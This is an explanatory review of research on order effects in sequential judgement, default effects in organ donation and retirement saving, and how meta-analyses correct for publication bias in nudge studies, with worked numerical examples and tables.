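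Nearly all of these experiments took minutes, while people usually learn whether a medicine works over days or weeks. Rottman and Zhang used mobile phones to study learning over this longer timescale, and found that people could notice a cause becoming stronger or weaker. They had earlier found tentative evidence that judgements shift towards recency when learning is spread over many days. Short laboratory experiments may therefore understate how much recent experience counts in ordinary life.

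### Giving old evidence too little weight

Recency may also result from base-rate neglect, the tendency to give background proportions too little weight. In a series of judgements, everything a person has learned so far becomes the background for the next item. If people underweight that background every time, they give the oldest evidence the least weight because they have discounted it the most times.

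Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs*, write this as a variant of Bayes's rule. The rule multiplies odds, so it adds their logarithms:

log odds after = *a* × log odds before + *b* × log likelihood ratio

Bayes's rule sets both weights to 1. In sequential base-rate neglect, *a*, the weight on the prior, is less than 1. If *a* is 0.88, a value from the researchers' simulations, the first of eight items counts only 0.88⁷, or 41%, as much as the last.

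Suppose one box holds 60% blue beads and 40% green, and another holds the reverse. Someone draws eight beads from one of the boxes, five blue and three green. Each blue bead multiplies the odds of the mostly blue box by 1.5 and each green bead divides them by 1.5, so the correct probability that the beads came from the mostly blue box is 69%, whatever the order of the draws. A person with *a* = 0.88 and *b* = 1 would say 74% if the five blue beads came last and 50% if they came first.

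The formula also limits such a person's confidence. Even an endless run of blue beads would count for no more than 1 ÷ (1 − 0.88), or about 8.3 beads, so confidence in the mostly blue box would never exceed 97%. A strong belief therefore hardly rises after another item that agrees with it, but falls a lot after one that conflicts with it.

Ashinoff and colleagues tested this online with beads drawn from boxes with different mixtures. Participants gave nine estimates per trial, one before the first bead and one after each of the eight beads. The sequences came in mirror-image pairs, so each person saw the same beads in both orders. The payment rule rewarded honest estimates. In two studies, the first with 151 participants, people gave more weight to recent beads and to beads that conflicted with what they already believed, as the formula predicts.

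Unlike the belief-adjustment model, this formula can account for what Tubbs and colleagues found with consistent evidence. When two items point the same way but differ in strength, putting the stronger one last leads to a more extreme belief, and this effect grows with the difference in strength.

Ashinoff and colleagues also suggest that people might discount their earlier beliefs because their memory of what they believed a moment ago is imprecise. They found some support for this in how variable people's answers were. On this view, recency is an error by the standard of probability theory but a reasonable response to an unreliable memory.

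### Most people may show no order effect

An average can make a bias look universal when only some people have it. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) had participants use four signals to guess which of two states was true, reporting a probability after each signal. The signals were right 60% of the time for some groups and 80% for others. In the sequences that tested for order effects, three signals agreed and the position of the one conflicting signal varied.

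If each signal is right 60% of the time, three signals for one state and one against it should produce a 69% belief in that state, whatever order they come in. In almost every comparison, most participants showed no order effect. Only a quarter to a third did, but their final belief in that state was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last, and they often ended up favouring the wrong state.

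If 30% of people have an order effect of 40 points and the rest have none, the average effect is 12 points, which could easily be mistaken for a mild bias that everyone shares. To measure a particular judge's order effect, an investigator should therefore test that person on several sequences. Sarnoff found that those who overreacted in one sequence tended to do so in others.

The details also count against the idea that old evidence fades steadily, which would make a conflicting signal matter less with each further step into the past. In Sarnoff's minority group, it mattered a great deal whether the conflicting signal was the latest one, but it hardly mattered whether it had come one or two steps earlier. These people overreacted to a surprise, then corrected themselves as soon as the next signal arrived. Sarnoff cites another recent study, by Kieren and colleagues, that found the same pattern.

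A second finding challenges both formulas above, which assume that a person's current belief sums up everything they have seen. Sarnoff tested this by telling participants a starting probability and showing them a single signal, then comparing their answers with those they gave when they had reached the same starting probability themselves, signal by signal. If the assumption holds, the answers should match. But among people without an order effect, beliefs were more extreme in the sequence, by up to 15 points.

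People seem instead to look back over all the signals. Two signals for a state and one against support it exactly as much as a single signal for it, yet participants' beliefs were 4 to 10 points higher when they had seen more signals, even after Sarnoff allowed for their previous belief. Schreiner, Rebholz and colleagues reached a similar view in *Effects of Scientific Evidence Presentation Formats*, based on an experiment in which 930 Americans read invented study results. Participants changed their beliefs more when they saw the results together than one at a time. The researchers suggest that people recall individual results and combine them when they need an answer, rather than keeping a running total.

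### Evidence in court

Criminal trials have a fixed order. In England and Wales the defence may speak last before the verdict, while in US federal courts the prosecution gets a final rebuttal. If jurors show a recency effect, these rules favour the side that speaks last.

In some early experiments with mock jurors, people were more likely to convict when they heard the incriminating testimony first. Many other experiments found a recency effect. In one by Costabile and Klein, a crucial piece of incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts when it came from the last witness than from the first.

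Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, suspected that the results conflict because some researchers ask for a judgement after every item and others do not. They gave 159 people a summary of a case resembling that of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of murdering her two sons. The summary came with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some participants estimated the probability of guilt after each item, and others only after each set of four.

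Those who judged item by item gave final estimates that averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, a recency effect of 19 points. Their verdicts also depended on the order. Order made no clear difference to the estimates or verdicts of those who judged each set as a whole. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set item by item and the second as a whole. Their estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

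These results go against the belief-adjustment model, which predicts recency for complex evidence however people give their judgements. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge a set as a whole build a coherent story from it, so the order of the two sides matters less. They acknowledge that eight short items may not have been demanding enough to force people to update one step at a time.

Participants also said how likely each new piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, which gave Qiao and Lagnado a likelihood ratio for every person and item. Judgements made item by item were generally close to what Bayes's rule implied from these ratios and the person's previous estimate. If people roughly followed the rule at each step but still reached different final estimates when the order changed, the order may have affected how strong they thought each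 item was, or small errors at each step could have added up.

The group that judged whole sets of evidence showed no clear order effect but followed Bayes's rule less well. When the defence came last, they put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, although their ratings of the evidence implied 63%. A judge can therefore show no order effect and still weigh the evidence badly.

Real jurors give one verdict at the end, which is closer to the condition without recency, but they also hear far more evidence over a much longer time. A test of a particular judge should copy the way that person works, because asking for an estimate after every item can create a recency effect that would not otherwise occur.

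## How to measure default effects

Researchers measure a default effect by comparing two groups. One group gets an option unless they refuse it (opt-out), and the other gets it only if they ask for it (opt-in). The effect is the share who end up with the option under opt-out minus the share under opt-in. In Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 experiment on organ donation, people imagined that they had just moved to a new state and chose whether to be donors there. The share who chose to be donors was 82% when they were donors by default and 42% when they were not, so the default effect was 40 percentage points.

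A third group had no default and had to choose. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the experiment with nearly 500 people in each group:

| | Opt-in | No default | Opt-out | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 experiment | 42% | 79% | 82% | 40 points |
| Repeat | 62.5% | 69.7% | 73.5% | 11 points |

The third group, which had no default, shows which default changed people's answers. In the original experiment, the opt-in default lowered the share of donors by 37 points relative to this group, while the opt-out default raised it by only 3. In the repeat, the figures were about 7 and 4, and the 4-point rise could easily be due to chance. The opt-out default therefore did little to push reluctant people into agreeing. Most of the gap between the two defaults came from people who would say yes if they had to answer but did not when "no"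 was already selected.

Requiring people to choose is the closest an investigator can get to seeing what they would pick without a default, though it is not perfectly neutral, because people with no settled view have to form one on the spot. Some employers use this method to enrol staff in retirement plans. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, describe a large company that first required new staff to choose and later switched to opt-in. Three months after staff joined, participation was 28 percentage points higher among those who had to choose. Staff under opt-in took two and a half years to reach the same level, which suggests that many of the late joiners had wanted to save all along but had put it off.

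The question must be worded the same way under both defaults. In another classic experiment, people said whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys, and the default had a large effect. When Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated it, about 61% agreed under either default, but the phrasing made a large difference. About 92% answered yes to "Notify me", and about 71% to "Do NOT notify me". If everyone had read the question carefully, the two figures should have totalled roughly 100%. Many people probably missed the "NOT", so if a study had changed the phrasing along with the default, misreading could have looked like a default effect.

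### How large the effect is

The main meta-analysis, *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), combined 58 datasets with 73,675 people, all comparing opt-in with opt-out. The average standardised effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, uptake was on average about 27 percentage points higher under opt-out than under opt-in. The analysis left out comparisons with a group that had to choose without a default, so it cannot separate how much opt-out raised uptake from how much opt-in lowered it.

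To pool yes-or-no choices with amounts of money, Jachimowicz and colleagues converted percentages into *d* with an arcsine formula. Its usual form, with angles in radians, is:

*d* = 2 × arcsin √(share under opt-out) − 2 × arcsin √(share under opt-in)

This formula gives a *d* of about 0.86 for the 2003 organ donation experiment and 0.24 for the repeat. The same difference in percentage points produces a larger *d* near 0% or 100%. A rise from 5% to 15% gives 0.34, while a rise from 45% to 55% gives 0.20.

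Results varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets and no clear effect in ten. In the other two datasets, people chose the option less often when it was the default. About 98% of the variation was due to something other than chance. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and seemed smaller for environmental choices, but these and the other features the researchers examined explained little of the variation. A new default may therefore have an effect well above or below the average.

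A check for unpublished studies suggested that, if anything, eight studies with larger effects were missing. Adding them would raise the average to 0.80. Such checks are less reliable when results vary this much, and researchers still dispute how much selective publication has inflated the average effect of nudges in general.

### Why people keep the default

Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three explanations, which can operate together. People may take the default as advice (endorsement), treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching (endowment), or keep it because that takes less effort (ease). A plain comparison of opt-in with opt-out can't separate them, but a study can record signs of each or vary one while holding the others constant:

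| Explanation | What to record | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | What people think of whoever set the default | Who set it, or whether a coin toss did |
| Endowment | The thoughts people report while deciding | Whether one option is described as the current arrangement |
| Ease | How long people take to decide | Whether switching takes a click or a form |

In one experiment of this kind, defaults were less effective when people distrusted whoever had set them. The same may be true of algorithmic recommendations that take effect unless someone overrides them.

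Few of the 58 datasets included such measures, so two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each explanation. On a scale from 0 to 2, each extra point for endorsement went with a *d* that was 0.32 higher. Studies likely to trigger endowment had effects about 0.31 larger than other studies. Ratings of ease made no difference. These results are tentative, because the coders agreed only moderately on endorsement and ease, and the result for endowment weakened in a second analysis.

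The result for ease is weak evidence about real policies, because the studies hardly varied the effort of switching, whereas governments and companies often vary it. Chileans could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarised statement.

### Retirement saving: joining a plan and building up savings

Many US employers offer a retirement savings account called a 401(k), into which employees pay part of their salary. Under automatic enrolment, new staff contribute a set percentage of pay unless they opt out. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared staff at a large company who had joined before and after it introduced automatic enrolment. Among people who had been there for 3 to 15 months, 37% of those who joined before the change participated, compared with 86% of those who joined after it.

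That is a default effect of 49 points on joining the plan, but the plan is meant to provide money in retirement, which also depends on how much people contribute. Automatic enrolment can lower some people's saving, because those who would have chosen a higher rate may stay at the default. At one company, 24% of staff contributed 6% of their pay when the default was 3%, and 49% did so when the default was 6%. The lower default kept many people below the rate that earned the full employer match.

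In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured the long-run effect of defaults on savings at nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. The new rules applied only to new staff, so the researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

For each person, the researchers worked out how much money would have been left in the account at the end of the job, assuming investments earned 5% a year. They included employer contributions the person was entitled to keep and subtracted estimated cash withdrawals on leaving. They then calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same amount, which let them compare someone who stayed for one year with someone who stayed for five.

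At the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the estimated effect shrank with each factor the researchers took into account:

| What the estimate includes | Increase in saving, as a share of pay |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year only | 2.2% |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8% |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.5% |
| Cash withdrawn on leaving | 0.6% |

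For someone earning $50,000, the first figure is $1,100 a year and the last is $300. The first drop occurs because people who were not automatically enrolled join later or raise their contributions faster. The second occurs because staff can keep the employer's contributions only after working there long enough. The last and largest drop occurs because people cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts when they left an employer, and because automatic enrolment most affects the people least keen to save.

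The average increase across all nine firms was also 0.6% of pay. Automatic yearly increases added only 0.2% at firms that already had automatic enrolment, partly because most staff did not accept them. In a wider group of 21 firms, only 43% of staff accepted the first increase.

Many earlier studies missed much of this because they followed only people who stayed with the same employer. At firms whose automatic savings plans are run by Vanguard, an investment company, 52% of new staff leave within three years. But the new estimate rests on the assumption that people who leave join a firm with the same kind of plan and behave as they did before, and it comes from a small sample of nine firms.

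The United Kingdom introduced automatic enrolment at large employers first, so for several years some workers moved from a firm that had it to one that did not. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2019) compared them with people who joined the same firms from employers without automatic enrolment. Those who came from firms with automatic enrolment were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's pension plan, and they contributed less, by 0.35% of pay. So automatic enrolment did not seem to create a lasting habit of saving.

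Even if the money stays in the account, people may not be richer by the full amount, because they may borrow more. Beshears and colleagues could measure this because small British employers had to start automatic enrolment on randomly assigned dates. Each month of automatic enrolment added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to debts such as credit cards and personal loans, so the extra debt offset about a fifth of the new saving. The researchers point out that withdrawals and borrowing are not necessarily harmful, since someone between jobs may need the cash.

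### Organ donation: consent and actual donors

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. On average, about 98% of people counted as consenting to donate their organs after death in the seven countries with opt-out laws, compared with about 15% in the four with opt-in laws. The opt-in figure counts only people who have said they consent, so it isn't directly comparable with the opt-out figure, which includes everyone who has not objected, even those who have never thought about it. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig told a German parliamentary committee that counting people this way can create uncertainty about what the dead person wanted, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates*.

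Consent is also only one condition for a donation. Hospitals need trained staff and a system for matching organs to patients, and in many opt-out countries relatives can still refuse. Johnson and Goldstein estimated a far smaller gap in actual donors, with 16.4 per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed experiments and comparisons across countries and over time, and concluded that opt-out is associated with more donations and transplants but is one factor among many.

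Opt-in and opt-out countries also differ in religion, wealth and health care, so Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed five places that switched from opt-in to opt-out: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. They estimated the trend in donations from dead donors in each place and tested whether the rate changed after the switch. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law. The switch was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. Donations also did not grow faster after the switch.

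Schulze Spuentrup (2024), in *Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?*, reached the opposite conclusion for two of the same places. The paper used a method called synthetic control, which compares a country that changed its law with a weighted average of countries that did not. For Argentina, the average was 54% Scotland and 27% Germany, and the rest was Northern Ireland and Ireland. A computer chose these weights so that the average resembled Argentina before the switch in donation rate and in features such as health spending. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between Argentina's donation rate and the weighted average after the switch.

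In the 14 years after its switch, Argentina averaged 13.9 donors per million people, 40% more than the 9.9 in its stand-in. Wales averaged 15.6 over four years, 34% more than its stand-in's 11.6. To check whether chance could explain these gaps, Schulze Spuentrup repeated the calculation for each of the 12 countries that had kept opt-in, as if they had switched too. Wales and Argentina were each ranked separately against those 12 by the size of the gap relative to how closely each country had matched its stand-in beforehand. Wales came first of 13 and Argentina came second. A country picked at random would come first about 8% of the time, so the result for Wales is suggestive and the one for Argentina is weaker.

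Another problem with the Argentinian estimate is that the 40% includes more than the effect of the default. Argentina had already begun to pull ahead of its stand-in before the law took effect in December 2005, which Schulze Spuentrup attributes to the public debate about the law. The rate also climbed steeply after 2016, when a 12-year-old girl waiting for a heart transplant ran a campaign that attracted wide attention. After her death, Argentina passed a second law that made it harder for relatives to refuse.

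The two studies disagree largely because they use different methods to estimate what would have happened without the switch. Where donations were already rising, Dallacker and colleagues assumed the rise would have continued, while Schulze Spuentrup assumed donations would have followed the stand-in, which barely changed. Dallacker and colleagues also averaged over five places. Schulze Spuentrup excluded Chile, which had given registered donors priority for transplants as well as changing the default.

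A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading for opt-out organ donation in Wales. In the first 18 months of opt-out, the consent rate among potential donors was 61%, significantly higher than in the three years before, according to *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation*. But the rate also rose in the rest of the United Kingdom, which still had opt-in, from 58.6% to 63.1%.

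### Do opt-out laws reduce living donation?

Living people can donate a kidney or part of their liver, so a law that increased donation after death could still fail to increase the total if fewer living people donated. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in. They subtracted the opt-in countries' change in donation rates from the change in the countries that switched, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

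| | Change after switching, per million people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Donors after death | +1.21 (7% more) | −0.70 to 3.12 |
| Living donors | −4.59 (29% fewer) | −8.63 to −0.55 |

The average rise in donation after death was small, but the estimates differed widely between countries. Donation rose by an estimated 5 or so donors per million in Argentina and Wales, close to Schulze Spuentrup's estimate, but fell by about 3 in England.

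Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to donate while alive because they think opt-out has solved the organ shortage. In a survey of 435 people, Austrians, who have an opt-out law, were less willing than Germans, who have opt-in, to donate to a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, but just as willing to donate to close family. The survey fits the explanation, but the unchanged willingness to donate to close family makes a 29% fall in living donations hard to account for. Altruistic donations made up only 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–20 and 7% in the United States in 2021, so even if they had all stopped, the total would have fallen by much less than 29%.

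The economist Stefan Felder argues that the fall in living donors is not real. His reply makes two main objections, according to the University of Basel's *Does the opt-out system lead to crowding-out of living organ donations?* First, the result depends heavily on including Turkey and Cyprus, where rates of living donation fluctuate wildly, among the comparison countries. Second, Güntürkün and colleagues assumed that the laws began to affect people before they came into force. England, the Netherlands and Scotland all switched in 2020 or 2021, so this assumption placed more of the pandemic's disruption in the period treated as after the switch. When Felder dropped the assumption, the fall in living donors disappeared and the rise in deceased donors became significant.

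In *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, Felder and Abbasi (2025) compared 26 countries from 2002 to 2022. Those with opt-out laws had 6.86 more transplants from dead donors per million people and 6.81 fewer from living donors, so the totals were almost identical. Felder and Abbasi attribute half of the gap in living donation to the larger supply of organs from dead donors in opt-out countries. On this account, relatives have less reason to give a kidney when a patient is likely to get one anyway. That would be a sensible response to the larger supply rather than the result of a mistaken belief that the shortage is over.

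But only the Netherlands changed its law during that period, and most of the opt-out countries have Catholic majorities, while most of the opt-in countries do not. The comparison therefore can't show that changing the law would reduce living donation. Three of the six switches that Güntürkün and colleagues studied came during the pandemic, so it is too early to say whether switching has that effect.

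The number of donors also doesn't measure how many patients benefit or how long they live. A dead donor can provide two kidneys and other organs, but patients tend to live longer with a kidney from a living donor.

### Is keeping a default an error?

Default effects look like errors when judged by consistency. In the repeat of the organ donation experiment, people were randomly assigned a form, and the share who became donors differed by 11 points between the forms. At least 11 in every 100 people would therefore have become donors with one form but not the other, solely because of the form. Unless they had no preference, one of those outcomes was wrong for them. People sometimes say that their current outcome is wrong for them. In a 2001 survey by Beshears and colleagues at a large US company, 68% of staff thought they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3%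 did.

Someone who keeps a default because it seems like good advice, or because switching is not worth the effort, may not be making a mistake. Others may not mind which option they get, so a default can change what they do without making them worse off.

Economists judge whether people keep a default to avoid effort by estimating how much opting out would have to cost for staying to be rational. For retirement plans, earlier estimates were $1,000 or more, which is hard to believe for filling in a form. Choukhmane estimates about $250. The earlier estimates treated the employer's contributions as lost if people did not join at once, but people can make up for much of the loss by contributing more later.

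Suppose a worker who joins a retirement plan a year late misses $1,500 in employer contributions. If the worker can never recover that money, only a cost of joining above $1,500 can explain the delay. If the worker can recover $1,300 later, a cost of $250 is enough. In Choukhmane's data, the typical worker who had not been automatically enrolled caught up in total contributions within three years.

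The $250 is still inferred from behaviour. It includes the effort of paying attention and working out what to do as well as the paperwork, so it doesn't show that the delay was wise. The model predicted behaviour reasonably well at 86 American firms and in the United Kingdom, none of which Choukhmane had used to estimate the cost. It also implies that raising an already positive default rate should make more people leave the plan, whereas loss aversion and anchoring predict the opposite. At those firms, more people did leave when the rate was raised.

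Whether automatic enrolment makes people better off depends on the standard used to judge welfare. In Choukhmane's model, opt-in is better if policymakers value the future exactly as workers do, but automatic enrolment is better if policymakers are more patient than workers or care more about people on low incomes.

A default that suits hardly anyone provides a clearer test. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a British firm that enrolled new staff at 12% of pay, four times a common American default. The employer added nothing to the first 12% but matched every pound contributed between 12% and 18%. Someone earning £30,000 who contributed 12% for two years would save £7,200 and receive no matching money. If they contributed 6% in one year and 18% in the next, they would still put in £7,200, but the employer would add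 £1,800.

After a year, only 25% of staff were still at the poor default of 12%, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. However, 66% of the same staff still had the default investments. People may have had some idea of how much to save but little idea of how to invest it, in which case following the default was a reasonable way to take advice. The default investments may also have suited them better than the default saving rate did.

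Employees who stayed at the 12% default contribution rate earned about a third less than the pattern among colleagues who chose other rates would predict. It is unlikely that low earners stayed simply because 12% suited them, since those who opted out moved further from it than high earners did. Beshears and colleagues conclude that low earners face greater obstacles to making an active choice, such as procrastination or a lack of financial expertise. The firm had no comparison group under opt-in, so the study can't show how much the default changed total saving, but it does suggest that a badly chosen default harms low earners most.

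## Working out how much of a published effect is real

Most of the average effects in the earlier sections come from published studies. Researchers are more likely to write up a result, and journals to accept it, if it is statistically significant or goes in the expected direction. This publication bias can make the published average too high even if every study was honest and well run.

Suppose many teams test a nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that doesn't alter the options or their prices. Its true standardised effect is 0.2, and each team compares two groups of 50 people. Chance will scatter the teams' estimates around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. An estimate has to exceed about 0.39 to be significant by the usual 5% rule, and only about one team in six will get one that high. If only those teams publish, the average published estimate will be 0.50.

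| True effect | People per group | Studies with a significant positive result | Average of those results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 98% | 0.20 |

With 50 people per group, the published average would be about 0.5 whether the nudge had a small effect or none. With 800 per group, nearly every team testing a nudge with a small effect would get a significant result, so the published average would be close to the true effect.

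### What the corrections assume

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical one. Large studies sit close together at the top and small ones spread out below, so a complete set should look like a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies that found little effect are missing, there is a gap at the bottom left. Egger's test checks whether effects are larger in studies with larger standard errors, meaning less precise estimates. A funnel can also be lopsided when no studies are missing. For example, studies of face-to-face nudges tend to be small, and those nudges may work better than letters.

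Trim-and-fill assumes that the funnel plot would be symmetrical if no studies were missing. Suppose most studies cluster around 0.2, but two small ones found 0.6 and 0.8, with no counterparts on the other side. The method sets those two aside and finds the centre of the rest, which is 0.2. It then puts them back along with invented mirror-image studies at −0.2 and −0.4, which brings the average back to 0.2.

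Other methods fit a line relating each study's effect to its standard error, then extend it to a standard error of zero, where there would be no chance error. If studies with a standard error of 0.2 average an effect of 0.5, and those with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.3, a straight line gives a corrected effect of 0.1. If the inflation instead grows with the square of the standard error, the same figures give 0.23. Both versions treat any link between a study's size and its effect as bias.

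A selection model estimates how likely different kinds of result are to be published. Suppose that in the first example, with 50 people per group and a true effect of 0.2, journals publish all the significant results and a tenth of the others. Out of every 100 studies, readers will see the 17 significant ones, which average 0.50, and about eight of the other 83, which average 0.14. The published average is 0.38. A model that knew about the one-in-ten chance would count each of those eight about ten times:

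(17 × 0.50 + 83 × 0.14) ÷ 100 = 0.20

In practice the model has to estimate that chance from the published results, by comparing them with the results expected if none were missing. This requires assuming a shape for the spread of true effects, usually a bell curve.

Bayesian model averaging combines several corrections for bias instead of relying on one. It fits many models, with and without a true average effect and with different kinds of bias or none, and gives more weight to those that predict the data better. If a model with no effect gets 75% of the weight and a model with an effect of 0.4 gets 25%, the combined estimate is 0.1, although neither model estimates that value. The method also produces a Bayes factor, which here is how many times more likely the data are if the average effect is zero than if it isn't.

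### The dispute over nudges

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of nudges, including defaults, reminders and letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours'. After they corrected an early version of the data, the average was *d* = 0.43, from 447 effects. Egger's test showed that the funnel plot was lopsided, with effects about 0.21 larger for every extra 0.1 of standard error. They estimated the average under moderate and severe publication bias, but thought the funnel plot only partly supported the severe case. Their main result was the average without any adjustment for publication bias.

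Two replies published together in July 2022 reanalysed the same data: *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues) and *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues).

| Analysis | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, no correction | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming moderate bias | 0.31 |
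| Mertens and colleagues, assuming severe bias | 0.08 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, trim-and-fill | 0.08 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, only studies large enough to detect the effect reliably | 0.07 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, selection model | −0.01 |
| Maier and colleagues, Bayesian averaging | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues, Bayesian averaging, most precise result from each study | 0.11 |

The title of the second reply is stronger than its results. The Bayes factor for all the effects together was 0.95, so the data were about equally likely with or without an average effect. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the data were about three times likelier if there was an effect. Their evidence against an effect was much stronger for nudges that give people information (Bayes factor 34) and for those that help people act on their intentions, such as reminders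 (Bayes factor 9).

Defaults belong to the remaining category, nudges that change how options are arranged. The average effect for this category fell from 0.58 to 0.12 after correction, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.43. The Bayes factor was 1.12, which is inconclusive. When only the most precise results were used, the estimate was 0.23, and the data were about three times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none. The category also includes other techniques, such as changing the range of options, so neither estimate is for defaults alone. Szaszi and colleagues warned against expecting large and consistent effects, but made an exception for defaults. They cited the 2019 meta-analysis of defaults, whose own check for missing studies had found no sign of inflation.

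### Is the average worth correcting?

In *Meaningless Means #1*, a 2022 post on the blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn objected to both the original average and the corrected ones. They looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two of the categories, reminders and food.

The largest effect of a reminder came from a study of text messages to teenagers about going to bed on time. The texts had no clear effect across all 46 participants, but the meta-analysis included only the significant result for the 20 white participants (*d* = 1.18). The smallest effect came from a study in Denmark, where slightly fewer students chose a vegetarian meal when it was labelled "dish of the day". The researchers had not randomly assigned individual students to see the label.

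The largest food effect, *d* = 3.08, came from a cafeteria study in which customers ate more on days when their pasta portions were 50% larger. Barbara Rolls, an author of that study, told Data Colada that it involved no nudging. The lowest, −0.24, came from a menu that listed the vegetarian dishes separately. The researchers had expected this to put people off those dishes, so the result could equally count as a success.

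The average of such results is of little use to anyone planning a reminder or a new menu. Simmons and colleagues also considered a corrected average of zero implausible, because some nudges clearly have large effects and others would have to backfire badly to cancel them out.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack made a more technical objection in September 2026, in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* The selection model and the Bayesian analysis both assume that true effects follow a bell curve. Most of the observed effects are small and positive, with a long tail of large ones, which looks like the right half of a bell curve centred near zero. Fitting a whole curve therefore implies a left half of nudges that backfired and were never published. But 91% of the observed effects are positive, and Schimmack argues that the true effects may be lopsided, with many close to zero,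 some large and few negative, in which case much less is missing.

Schimmack then analysed only the positive results, using a method that does not assume a bell curve. After he corrected for selection, their average was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60). He estimated that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

He also explained that *d* was enormous for the pasta because everyone who finished the dish got the same score, the full portion, so scores varied very little. For the calories in the whole meal, *d* was about 0.8.

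### Which claims can hold together

The three main figures could all be right, because they are averages of different things. The 0.43 is the average of the effects Mertens and colleagues collected. The figures near zero are estimates for all the nudges that researchers tested, including any whose results were never published. The 0.37 covers only nudges that gave a positive result.

Many nudges could work even if the average effect is zero. Schimmack calculates that true effects in the selection model have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero, about one nudge in six has a true effect above 0.5. But a policymaker can use 0.37 as a forecast only if they know in advance that the nudge will give a positive result. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that nobody can yet reliably predict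 when a nudge will work, do nothing or backfire.

The disagreement is over how many negative results are missing. If a nudge's true effect is 0.05 and a study's standard error is 0.2, about 40% of such studies should produce a negative estimate by chance. So if many true effects are close to zero, as Schimmack suggests, far more than 9% of the results should be negative unless the studies were very large. Some selection is therefore likely, but estimating how much from the published results requires an assumption about how the true effects are distributed.

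The Data Colada objection applies to all three figures. If studies of pasta portions and bedtime texts don't belong in one average, correcting that average for bias won't make it useful. Schimmack largely agrees and says there is no single effect of nudging.

### Trials with a complete record

A record of every trial an organisation has run removes most of this guesswork. For *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos obtained such records from two "nudge units", teams that test nudges for US government agencies. They compared 126 of the units' trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. Every trial measured whether people did something, such as keeping an appointment, so the results are in percentage points.

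| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Share doing it without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Typical number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

A typical academic trial would usually have failed to detect an effect of 1.4 points. The journals also showed signs of selection, since trials whose best result was just significant were more than four times as common as trials whose best result just missed significance. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a 10% chance of being written up and published. Even among the nudge units' own trials, significant results were over-represented in the 16 that became academic papers.

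Academics also nudged people in person more often, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. In the final version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

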